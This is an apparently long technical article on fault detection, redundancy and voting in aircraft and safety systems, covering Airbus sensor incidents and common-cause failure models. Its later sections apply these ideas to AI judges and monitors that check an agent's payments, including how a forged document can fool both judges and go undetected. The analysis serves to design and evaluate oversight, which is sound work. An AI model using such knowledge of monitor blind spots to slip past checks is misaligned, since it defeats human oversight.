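The false-alarm rate is very sensitive to the assumed noise. If the noise in the example is 20% larger than the designer believes, three exceedances in a row occur by chance about a hundred times as often. NASA reports that Shuttle engineers usually had to derive σ by analysis because tests had not produced enough suitable data. For some sensors, a 3σ input error was too large for the system to perform properly, so the engineers tightened the threshold and accepted the risk of more false alarms.

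A residual that depends on a model also contains the model's error, which grows as the system works harder. *Dynamic threshold generators for robust fault detection in linear systems* notes that in real applications the residual is often correlated with the control inputs, because the model is slightly wrong, and recommends a threshold that varies with those inputs. In Lou and colleagues' example, the healthy pair has a residual of 10 at a reading of 100 and 20 at 200, so a fixed threshold of 15 would give false alarms at the higher reading. A threshold of 4.24 plus a tenth of the reading would be 14.2 at 100 and 24.2 at 200, which covers the model's error and leaves room for noise at both.

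Niu and Cheng (2018), in *Fault Diagnosis Method Study for Complex System Based on Kalman Filters*, applied a threshold that varies with time and control activity to a simulated jet engine. They report no false alarms or misses, but the result they present is for a single faulty sensor. Deckert and colleagues also had to allow for changes in the wind, which in their simulations looked like an acceleration error of 3 metres per second squared for up to six seconds. They estimated the turbulence continuously and limited the weight of each sample in rough air, which makes the test slower in turbulence but keeps it fast in calm air.

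Wider thresholds during manoeuvres make faults harder to detect just when the aircraft may depend most on its sensors. Faults can also go unnoticed when a vehicle is barely rotating. In orbit, the Shuttle's rate gyros normally read close to zero, so a gyro that had failed at zero agreed with the working ones. NASA found this failure impossible to detect even with four gyros. The system could later disconnect a working gyro, or two working gyros if two others had failed unnoticed. The engineers' first remedy prevented these wrong disconnections but made the system switch frequently between gyros, which added noise to the flight controls and used up thruster fuel.

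Moving the threshold can only trade false alarms for misses. Reducing both requires a cleaner residual. *From theory to flight tests* (Goupil, Dayre and Brot, 2014) describes how Airbus did this for two control-surface faults. With a better model of the actuator, the flight computer could detect oscillations half as large as before. For a surface stuck in one position, engineers filtered the residual before the alarm decision, which let them halve the threshold.

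### From a single sample to a flight hour

Goupil and colleagues report that Airbus requires false alarms from such a monitor to be rarer than failures of the flight computer itself, and the probability that a fault occurs and goes undetected to be below one in a billion per flight hour. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the monitor may miss no more than one case in 10,000. Test flights alone cannot establish such low rates. Airbus tried the filter for stuck surfaces on 15 A380 flights totalling 70 hours. Even if there were no false alarms in that time, the true rate could be as high as one in 23 hours, at 95% confidence. Engineers therefore combine tests with simulation and calculation.

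Wheeler and colleagues show how to calculate the probabilities for two altimeters with an alarm threshold of 9 metres. Each possible history of faults gives the residual a known average and spread, so the Gaussian curve gives the probability that it lies within the threshold. They weight each result by the probability of that history and add them up. With sensors that fail about once in 1,000 hours, the results for an hour of flight are:

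| State of the sensors | Silence | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 97.09% | 2.71% |
| Fault | 0.0001% | about 0.2% |

An alarm is therefore much more likely to be false than true, by 2.71 to 0.2, even though the check detects 99.95% of faults. At the example's 20 samples a second, 2.71% amounts to nearly 2,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need a persistence rule or a higher threshold.

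The model gives every failed altimeter the same error, so if both have failed, their errors cancel when the check compares them. The chance that two independent sensors both fail within the hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.0001%, which matches the figure for misses. Almost every miss therefore occurs because both sensors have failed and still agree, and a cause that disabled both at once would make such misses more common.

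A certificate for flight also needs to state how often the whole system fails, which depends on what happens after an alarm. Hu and Seiler (2013), in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, analyse a system with a main sensor and a backup. A monitor watches the main sensor by means of other measurements and switches permanently to the backup when it detects a fault. The system fails if it delivers bad data for 20 samples in a row, which takes 0.2 seconds. Let *q* be the probability that a sensor fails within an hour, *D* the probability that the monitor detects the failure in time, and *F* the probability of a false alarm within the hour. The probability that the system fails within an hour is approximately

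*q*(1 − *D*) + *Dq*² + *Fq*(1 − *q*)

The terms correspond to a missed failure, a detected failure followed by a switch to a failed backup, and a false alarm that causes a switch from a good sensor to a failed backup. With *q* at 0.001 and a perfect monitor, the system fails one time in a million. If *D* is 99% and *F* is 1%, it fails 21 times in a million. A single sensor fails 1,000 times in a million, and three sensors with a simple vote fail about three times in a million.

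The monitor makes matters worse if *F* exceeds *D*, because it then abandons a good sensor more readily than a bad one. This can easily happen by accident. The system takes 100 samples a second, so a threshold of three standard deviations would make a false alarm within the hour practically certain. Reducing *F* to 1% requires a threshold of about 5.5 standard deviations. That threshold still catches an error of six standard deviations within 0.2 seconds, but it has only about a 0.4% chance of catching an error of two standard deviations in that time.

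Hu and Seiler find that for errors of up to two standard deviations, even the best threshold leaves the system about as unreliable as a single sensor. For errors of ten standard deviations, the best threshold lowers the failure rate to near one in a million, which is better than the rate for three voting sensors. They do not expect a real system to achieve this, because the calculation ignores failures in the extra instruments that the monitor uses. It also assumes that the main sensor and the backup fail independently.

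### Disagreement without a fault

Channels can also disagree when all of them work correctly. Two programs may give slightly different numbers for the same input because they round at different points. Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei describe the usual response, *inexact voting*, which accepts small differences. They warn that a fixed tolerance can cause problems in safety-critical systems and propose a variable one instead.

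A tolerance on the final output fails if the program makes a decision along the way. Suppose a plant must shut down when pressure reaches 100. One program calculates 99.9999 and leaves the plant running, while another calculates 100.0001 and shuts it down. Both calculations are as accurate as the specification requires, but the outputs are opposite. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identified this problem in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs for one specification and votes on their outputs. The paper showed that nobody can guarantee consistent results when the programs make decisions by comparing finite-precision numbers, so the vote may not reach a consensus even though no program has failed.

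Making the comparison more lenient only moves the point at which the programs can disagree. If both programs treat 99.99 as close enough to 100, they will disagree whenever their results fall on opposite sides of 99.99. The programs can instead exchange their calculated pressures, agree on one value and compare it with the limit. But every program must then calculate the same intermediate quantity at the same point, which restricts how differently the teams can write them.

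How much this matters depends on the task. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the example of two trains approaching a junction. Stopping either train is safe, but the programs must agree on which one to stop. For a reactor near its limit, either decision is acceptable, and a disagreement only delays the shutdown until the reading is clearly past the limit. Bishop also describes an experiment in which testers compared separately written programs for a reactor. One discrepancy was a small numerical error within the specified tolerance, and another might not have been a fault under a reasonable reading of the specification.

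The same problem arises when AI judges give scores near a policy's cut-off. If two judges score the risk of a payment at 0.49 and 0.51, and the rule blocks anything above 0.5, their verdicts conflict although their scores are almost identical. Comparing the scores before applying the cut-off avoids this false alarm. It can also reveal a large disagreement between judges whose verdicts match, such as when both block a payment but one scores it 0.51 and the other 0.99.

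### What replaces the residual in an AI system

Many AI outputs are text or verdicts, which can't be subtracted from each other to give a residual. The simplest substitute is the share of repeated answers that agree. A monitor might ask a model the same question ten times and raise an alarm if fewer than seven answers match. This share is subject to sampling noise. If the model gives its usual answer 80% of the time, the alarm sounds in 12% of these checks. If it does so only 60% of the time, the question still passes 38% of them. More samples would separate the two cases better but would take more computation.

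Counting matches requires deciding which answers mean the same thing. "Payment is due on 1 March" and "payment falls due at the start of March" may or may not be equivalent, depending on the contract. Developers often have another model decide, and measures such as semantic entropy, which describes how widely answers spread across different meanings, depend on these decisions. Even a low error rate can cause many false alarms, because ten answers form 45 pairs. If the comparing model wrongly separates 2% of equivalent pairs, and its mistakes are independent, a rule that raises an alarm on any mismatch would flag 60% of sets of ten equivalent answers.

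Numerical scores can be subtracted, but two models may use the same scale differently. If one judge usually scores two points lower than another on a ten-point scale, a difference of zero is more unusual than a difference of two. The developer can measure the usual offset on ordinary cases and subtract it from later differences.

When judges can only approve or block, the alarm threshold has few possible settings. Three judges can split only 3–0 or 2–1, so the designer chooses between reacting to any dissent and never reacting. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) proposed a reliability model for programs with few possible outputs, in which agreement and correctness are separate events.

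The distribution of the noise is harder to determine than the form of the residual. An engineer can leave a thermometer in a bath of constant temperature and measure how its readings scatter. There is no equivalent test for a language model, whose answers scatter by different amounts for different questions. Suppose two models disagree on 3% of routine questions and 25% of legal ones, with no real errors in either group. If legal questions rise from a tenth of the traffic to half, the false-alarm rate rises from about 5% to 14%, though neither model has changed. A new version of either model can also shift the rate. Setting separate thresholds for separate tasks serves the same purpose as widening an aircraft's thresholds during manoeuvres. It also has the same drawback, since an error on a legal question must be more obvious to raise an alarm.

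### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 payments, of which 10 are fraudulent. Two judges disagree about 90% of the fraudulent payments and 2% of the legitimate ones. The check raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so only 4.3% of its alarms point to fraud. The calculation is the same as for the altimeters. If *p* is the share of cases with a real fault, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

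*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

When *p* is very small, improving *D* hardly changes the share of alarms that are true. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift it only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would lift it to 31%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to put every flagged payment through a second check. If this check also catches 90% of frauds and flags 2% of legitimate payments, and its mistakes are unrelated to the original judges' mistakes, about 8 frauds and 4 legitimate payments remain flagged. Two thirds of the alarms are then true, but the second check misses one more fraud. Like waiting for several exceedances in a row, this method assumes that errors are independent. Asking the same judges again about the same documents is likely to repeat their mistakes. A check against the supplier's own records is more likely to add new information.

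The detection rate measured in a test may be too optimistic if the frauds in the test differ from those the check meets in use. Suppose 4 of the 10 frauds rely on a forged document that both judges read and believe. The judges then disagree about those payments 2% of the time, the same rate as for legitimate ones. The check catches about 5.5 of the 10 frauds instead of 9, and nobody could tell this from the number of alarms.

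### Setting the threshold and calling in a person

A developer can set the false-alarm rate without knowing the distribution of the noise, given a set of cases that people have confirmed to be good. Suppose there are 1,000 such cases, and the developer calculates a disagreement score for each and sets the threshold at the tenth highest. If the next good case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,001. It therefore has a 10 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the threshold, or about 1%. Statisticians use this argument in *conformal prediction*. It fails when the population changes, so the developer has to recalculate the threshold from new confirmed cases for new tasks and new model versions.

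The miss rate is harder to estimate because confirmed bad cases are scarce. If the check catches 27 of 30 known frauds, the observed detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. The known frauds may also be easier to catch than the rest, because a company that finds fraud by investigating disagreements will collect examples that made its judges disagree. A threshold tuned on those examples will look better than it is. To correct this, reviewers need to examine a random sample of payments on which the judges agreed, much as the F-8's program tested pairs of sensors that showed no disagreement.

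Whether to send an alarm to a person depends on costs as well as probabilities. If a review costs $5 and a fraudulent payment loses $2,000, a review is worthwhile when the probability of fraud exceeds 5/2,000, or 0.25%. In the example with 209 alarms, only 4.3% are true, but reviewing them all costs about $1,045 and saves $18,000. If the payments were $20 each, the probability would have to exceed 25%, and the same alarms would not justify a review.

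A system can also use two thresholds. Goupil and colleagues describe a scheme that gives a sensor reading full weight when it is close to an independent estimate, no weight when it is far from it, and gradually less weight in between. An AI monitor could let an action proceed when disagreement is low, block it when disagreement is high, and send the cases in between to a person. The width of that middle range depends partly on how many cases reviewers can examine properly, since 209 alarms at five minutes each take more than 17 hours.

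The reviewer also needs evidence that the judges did not have. A reviewer who reads only the forged invoice is likely to believe it too, but one who calls the supplier on a number from an old contract can find out that the bank account is wrong.

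## What has happened when aircraft sensor voting failed?

In 2008 and 2014, false readings of the angle of attack caused flight computers on three Airbus airliners to act wrongly or fail to act, although each aircraft had three sensors to measure it. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Each sensor has a small vane on the fuselage that turns with the airflow, and sends its reading to the flight computers through its own air data unit. When the calculated angle exceeds a limit, the computers lower the nose, a function Airbus calls high angle-of-attack protection.

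### Pamplona, 2014: two frozen sensors outvote the healthy one

On the morning of 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in rain. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (BFU) investigated what happened soon afterwards near Pamplona. The local times below come from its *Interim Report* (2015).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56 | Sensor 1 begins to give a constant reading of 4.2 degrees. |
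| 07:57 | Sensor 2 begins to give a constant reading of 4.6 degrees. |
| 08:03:52 | The co-pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the protection lowers the nose. The descent reaches about 4,000 feet per minute. |
| 08:04:54 | The flight computers reject unit 3, which carries the only correct reading. |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is level at 27,000 feet, with the commander holding the stick two thirds of the way back. |
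| 08:36 | The crew switch off unit 3. Nothing changes, so they switch it on again. |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off unit 2, and normal handling returns. |
| 09:49 | The aircraft lands safely. |

The computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any unit whose reading differed from the mean by more than a threshold. If units 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers calculated the angle from those two alone. The vanes had frozen at roughly the angle at which the aircraft was climbing, so for several minutes nothing seemed wrong.

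The protection's limit falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises. By 08:03:52 it had dropped to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the angle the computers had calculated. The autopilot tolerates an excess of up to 1 degree, but the protection acts immediately when a pilot is flying by hand. The co-pilot had noticed the warning band rising on the speed display and had reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have been a sensible response to a real risk of stalling, but with the sensors frozen, the acceleration lowered the limit further. After disconnecting the autopilot, the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below.

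A minute later, the comparison picked out the wrong unit, because the mean of three readings lies closer to the two that agree. If the true angle had fallen to 1.4 degrees, for example, the mean of 4.2, 4.6 and 1.4 would be 3.4. The frozen sensors would deviate from it by 0.8 and 1.2 degrees, and the healthy one by 2. If the true angle kept falling, the healthy sensor's deviation would reach the threshold first.

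The mistake also misled technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off unit 3 if necessary because the aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3. This had no effect, since the computers were already ignoring that unit. After reviewing the readings, the technicians told the crew at 08:52 that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and five minutes later that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

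With unit 3 rejected and unit 2 off, only unit 1 remained, so the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode that in this case removed the protection. Sensor 1 stayed frozen until the descent to land. The crew regained normal handling because they had disabled the function that used the false readings, not because the computers had found the faulty sensors.

### Perpignan, 2008: the protection does not act

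On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan during a flight to check its systems at the end of a lease. All seven people on board died. France's accident investigation bureau (BEA) found in its *Information Sheet I* that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight at 32,000 feet and did not move again.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days before the flight, probably without properly masking the gaps around the sensors. Water entered at least two of them and froze on the internal bearings during the flight. The sensors' heating warms the vane outside but not the body inside. The vanes stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees, both ordinary angles for cruising.

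The crew then tried to test the protection by slowing down until it activated. The captain pulled the stick fully back and waited, but the two frozen sensors still showed a cruising angle. If the A320's computers compared readings as the BFU describes for the closely related A321, the comparison would have shown two sensors in agreement and a third increasingly out of line. The aircraft was in fact about to stall, and the third sensor set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The recording ended 62 seconds later.

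The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The probable cause statement reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives describes the test as improvised and lists the low height as a contributing factor. Airbus's manual requires at least 10,000 feet for this check, and the crew began it at about 4,000. An air traffic controller had earlier disrupted the crew's programme by refusing permission for the planned manoeuvres. Neither airline pilot at the controls had specific training for check flights, and the BEA also criticised the coordination between them and a third pilot who was observing.

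As the aircraft slowed, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up. When the captain applied full thrust to recover, the stabiliser and engines together pitched the nose up so strongly that pushing the stick fully forward could not counter it. The automatic trim had disconnected by then. A message to trim by hand appeared, but the captain did not do so.

The crew could have discovered the failure before the stall. Their programme of checks listed minimum speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight and configuration. If the aircraft had reached the listed speed and the protection had not acted, they would have known to stop. But when the captain asked for the speeds, the observing pilot told him just to slow down until the automatic thrust came on, so the crew were relying on the system they were testing to signal the end of the test.

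At Pamplona, the limit fell below the frozen readings and triggered the protection when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling. At Perpignan, the aircraft's true angle rose far above the frozen readings, but the protection never activated. The same kind of fault therefore caused a false alarm at Pamplona and a miss at Perpignan, and no single change to the protection's limit would have helped in both cases.

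### Qantas flight 72, 2008: the majority was right

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The computers' nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the cause in its 2011 report, *In-flight upset*.

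One of the three air data units, unit 1, had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, among its correct readings. Some showed an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight, so this was not a common-mode failure. The computers compared each reading with the middle one of the three, detected unit 1's errors, and filtered out nearly all of its spikes.

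The error came from what the computers did after detecting a spike. They calculated the angle of attack from the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either deviated too far from the middle reading, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They rejected a unit for the rest of the flight only if it deviated for more than one second. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings without comparing them with each other.

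On the Qantas flight, a spike lasting less than a second started the 1.2-second wait, and another spike was present when the wait ended. The computers averaged angle-of-attack readings of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees, got about 26 degrees, and moved the elevators 10 degrees to lower the nose. Part of this movement came from the high angle-of-attack protection and part from a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. A second, weaker drop followed less than three minutes later.

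The spikes would have had no effect if the computers had used the middle reading, as they did for most measurements. Airbus did not use this method for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left.

This happened on a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when the computers rejected a correct sensor. Airbus then redesigned the calculation and added the 1.2-second wait. It chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely use an old value while manoeuvring, and it required a fresh reading before another wait could begin. Airbus therefore introduced the timing flaw while fixing a common-mode failure. The ATSB recommends that designers test the effect of different inputs in every mode of operation,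 especially when the system switches between modes.

### What changed afterwards

After the Qantas event, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off the affected unit if its fault message appeared. On 27 December 2008, the same type of fault occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the air data part of the unit after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus also rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second wait and to reject a unit whose angle-of-attack readings oscillate. Airbus reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found similar but less serious weaknesses.

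The Pamplona crew had found no procedure in their handbook that fitted their situation. In December 2014, Airbus told crews of the A320 family, which includes the A321, to switch off two of the three air data units if the protection acted wrongly. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made this procedure mandatory the next day. The procedure deliberately removes the protection, so the pilots must avoid a stall without it. Some A330s and A340s had already had a procedure for blocked sensors since December 2012, according to EASA's *AD 2013-0023* (2013).

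Regulators also required changes to the sensors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a case in which every angle-of-attack sensor on one aircraft became blocked during a climb and the protection activated. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) notes that the aircraft had cone-shaped mounting plates around its sensors. EASA ordered airlines to replace these plates with flat ones on the A320 family.

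In May 2015, EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors on aircraft that had the type involved at Pamplona. The replacements came from another manufacturer, which had designed them to work better in heavy rain. Airlines could keep the old type as the third, standby sensor. This mixture makes a weakness in one design less likely to disable all three sensors, but the two that the computers normally use still share a design.

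After reports of several incidents in which more than one sensor was blocked, Airbus developed software to detect blocked sensors on the A330 and A340. EASA later found that the software missed some cases, as FlightGlobal reported, and Airbus upgraded it again.

Analytical redundancy can also detect frozen vanes. In steady, level flight through still air, the angle of attack equals the aircraft's pitch angle, which gyroscopes measure without using the vanes. If the pitch angle is 2 degrees and all three vanes have frozen at 4.5 degrees, the vanes agree with each other but differ from the pitch angle by 2.5 degrees. The ATSB lists a comparison of pitch and angle of attack among the features that could have prevented the Qantas event or reduced its effects.

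### What the accidents reveal about frequency

Qantas flight 72 was the only event of its kind that the ATSB knew of in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The ATSB concluded that this rate was within the limit for a hazardous failure, about one in 10 million flight hours. But with only one event, the true rate could be from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion at 95% confidence, so the record can't show that the design met the limit.

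Estimating how often sensors freeze together is harder still. Two sensors can freeze at the same angle and thaw during the descent without anyone noticing. On the Perpignan aircraft, two sensors had been stuck for more than half an hour before the low-speed test. Investigators also seldom examine flights on which voting worked. The Qantas unit had sent similar spikes for about 30 minutes on a 2006 flight, with no reported effect on the flight path, and the ATSB examined that flight only after the 2008 injuries. We therefore cannot tell from a handful of accidents how often voting fails compared with how often it helps.

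Recorded data from ordinary flights would give a better estimate. The BFU obtained several analyses of how often individual sensors had given constant readings when the readings should have changed, but the analyses used different methods, and the BFU did not know all the details. Counts of single frozen sensors would also not be enough, because the danger depends on how often two freeze together.

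Airbus had considered that two wrong units could outvote a correct one when it designed the A320, and again for the A330 and A340. For the A330 and A340, it used failure analyses from the manufacturers of the air data units to calculate a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Such analyses can miss causes outside the units, such as water freezing in several sensors at once. At one in a billion per hour, a fleet flying 28 million hours would have less than a 3% chance of even one case. The known blockages are not enough to calculate a reliable rate, but they are good reason to doubt Airbus's estimate for sensors exposed to the same rain.

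## How is the chance of a joint failure calculated?

The simplest method is to multiply the channels' separate chances of failure. If each of two vanes on an airliner freezes on one flight in 10,000, and they freeze independently, both freeze on one flight in 100 million. But suppose that water gets into the sensors only on very wet flights, which make up 1% of the total, and that each vane then has a 1% chance of freezing, independently of the other. Each vane still freezes on one flight in 10,000 overall. But both freeze on 1% × 1% of wet flights, or one in a million of all flights, which is 100 times the rate calculated by the simple method.

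Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities works only if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Here it does, because a frozen vane suggests a wet flight, which makes a second failure more likely. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, warn against assuming independence in safety software. If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000 (a demand is an occasion when the system must act), it doesn't follow that both fail together on one in a million.

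### The beta factor

Engineers in process safety usually correct the product with a *beta factor*, the fraction of a channel's failures that hit all the redundant channels at once. Suppose each of two shutdown valves fails on 1% of demands and the beta factor is 10%. A shared cause then disables both valves on 0.1% of demands, and each valve fails separately on about another 0.9%. The chance that both fail is

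0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

If the valves failed independently, the chance of both failing would be 0.0001. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shared term, and adding a third valve of the same kind would not reduce that term. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities is even more misleading for more reliable valves. If each valve failed on one demand in 10,000 and the beta factor stayed at 10%, the chance of both failing would be about a thousand times the product.

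Fleming devised this model, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. The values engineers put into it vary widely.

| Where the value comes from | Beta factor |
|---|---|
| Humphreys's scoring method (1987) | 0.01% to 30% |
| IEC 61508 checklist, for logic units | 0.5% to 5% |
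| IEC 61508 checklist, for sensors and valves | 1% to 10% |
| Handbook for the oil and gas industry (2013) | 5% to 7% |
| Failure records from six oil and gas installations (2015) | 11% to 20% |
| US nuclear plants, for pairs of components | About 3% to 9% |

The scoring methods rely on expert judgement. Humphreys weighted eight features of a plant's design, operation and environment. The IEC 61508 checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, staff training and testing, and converts the total score into a beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) criticises the checklist for responding too little to improvements. A plant can separate its redundant components better and still get the same beta factor.

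Hauge and colleagues obtained their own values by reviewing about 12,000 maintenance notifications and discussing the failures with the staff who ran the equipment. They found that shared failures were two to four times as common as assumed in the industry's handbook. The rates differed greatly between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment.

Even with good records, the estimate depends on the formula used and can depend heavily on a single event. Among 346 level transmitters, 54 had dangerous failures that automatic tests did not detect. Thirteen of these came from three shared events, which hit nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. A different formula counts each shared event as two failures, however many transmitters it hit, and gives 13%. Without the event that hit nine transmitters, both formulas would give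 9%.

That event also shows a limit of the model, which assumes that a shared cause disables every channel in a group. Nuclear engineers in the US instead use *alpha factors*, which give the share of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) reproduces estimates from plant data for 1995 to 2005. In groups of three components, 98.1% of failure events involved one component, 1.3% involved two and 0.6% involved all three. Two failures are enough to defeat a two-out-of-three vote, but a system that needs only one working component would be defeated only by the 0.6% of events that involved all three.

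For pairs, 1.75% to 4.7% of events hit both components, depending on which years the analysts include. Each of these events counts as two component failures, so the figures correspond to beta factors of about 3.4% and 9%.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to AI. Three language models read chemical hazard statements from saved web pages, and a vote combined their answers. The researchers tried values from 0 to 100% for the fraction of failures that the models shared, rather than measuring it. Across that range, the upper estimate of the vote's failure rate rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%.

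The effect is small because the calculation defines the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failure rate, which was at most 3.6%, and assumes that a shared failure always hits all three models. It has no term for mistakes common to only the two weaker models, which could also decide the vote.

### Inputs of uneven difficulty

The beta factor measures how often channels fail together but doesn't explain why. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives an explanation for software. Programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers had no contact with each other.

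Imagine all the programs that teams might write for one specification, and let *q*(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. Pick two of these programs at random. On a given input, knowing that one has failed says nothing about the other, so both fail with probability *q*(*x*)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, average this over the inputs that the system meets in use. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

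P(both fail) = E[*q*]² + Var(*q*)

where E[*q*] is the average of *q* and Var(*q*) is its variance. The first term is the naive product. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Independent development therefore produces independent failures only in that unlikely case.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a joint failure rate of 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.000025. The true rate for two programs chosen at random is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025, which is a hundred times higher. If one program has failed, the input must be hard, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 0.5% to 50%.

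In this example, each additional program only halves the chance that all of them fail, whereas it would divide that chance by 200 if the programs failed independently. If every program failed on the same 0.5% of inputs, perhaps because the specification was wrong, the average program would be as reliable as before, but adding programs would not help at all.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often a majority vote would fail if the average program failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs and the hardest inputs caused 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. Because the inputs vary in difficulty, it would take 17. Eckhardt and Lee chose this distribution of difficulty for illustration because they had little data on real programs.

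On an input where more than half of all programs fail, a majority vote fails more often than a single program. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. But all three fail only 22% of the time, so extra programs can still help a check that raises an alarm at any disagreement, provided that their wrong answers differ from the right ones in a way the check can detect.

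The formula describes an average over many possible programs, and a particular pair may do much better or worse. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that a developer can't use the formula to predict the reliability of a new system, because estimating *q*(*x*) would take many programs written for the same task. The formula does explain why separately written programs tend to fail together, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

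A developer can still correct part of the error by measuring failures separately for different classes of input. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 1% of frauds on domestic invoices and 20% on foreign ones, and a tenth of the frauds are foreign. Each monitor misses 2.9% overall, so the naive product is 0.08%. If the monitors fail independently within each class, they jointly miss

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0041

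or 0.41% of frauds, about five times the product. Some foreign invoices are also harder than others, so the true figure is probably higher still. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that regulators treat such a sum as a limit and accept no claim of a lower joint failure rate.

### Channels built by different methods

Developers can try to make different inputs hard for different channels, for instance by requiring teams to use different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to this case. If *q*A(*x*) and *q*B(*x*) are the shares of programs that fail on input *x* under methods A and B, the chance that a program of each kind fails is

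P(both fail) = E[*q*A] × E[*q*B] + Cov(*q*A, *q*B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative when they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the two channels fail together less often than independent channels would.

Negative covariance is difficult to achieve. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, half of the programs fail on 1% of inputs, but each method has its own hard 1%. If the two sets of hard inputs are identical, the joint failure rate is 0.0025. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, it is 0.00125. To reach the naive product of 0.000025, they can share only one in 100. Removing even that overlap would lower the rate by only another 0.000025, so most of the benefit of using different methods comes from reducing positive covariance.

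Littlewood and colleagues report a negative covariance from one experiment, in which researchers had deliberately inserted errors. They call this case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A system built with different methods should still fail less often, on average, than one built with a single method, if the methods are equally good and either channel alone can make the system safe.

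Adding a program built with a different but worse method may not reduce joint failures. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for method A, and that programs built with A fail on half of them. Programs built with method B fail on 60% of those same inputs, and on many others. A mixed pair then fails together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.003, while two programs built with A fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025.

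For systems in which one working channel is enough, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, designers should use every available method and spread the channels over them as evenly as possible. With five channels and three methods, for example, a two-two-one split is better than three-one-one. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the channels disagree is such a system, because it detects an error as long as one channel is correct. Littlewood and Miller found no equally simple rule for two-out-of-three voting, where using different methods can even make the result less reliable.

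The test of hazard statements by Tunctürk and colleagues appears to show negative covariance. On seven substances with several hazard statements each, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 runs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. If these failures were independent, both models would fail in the same run about three times. Given the kinds of mistake they made, the vote would fail each time this happened, but it failed only once.

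Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If we picked one substance at random from the seven, and then separately picked three from the same seven, the chance of no overlap would be 4/7. The lack of overlap could therefore easily be luck, and it does not show that the models have complementary weaknesses.

### When multiplication is justified

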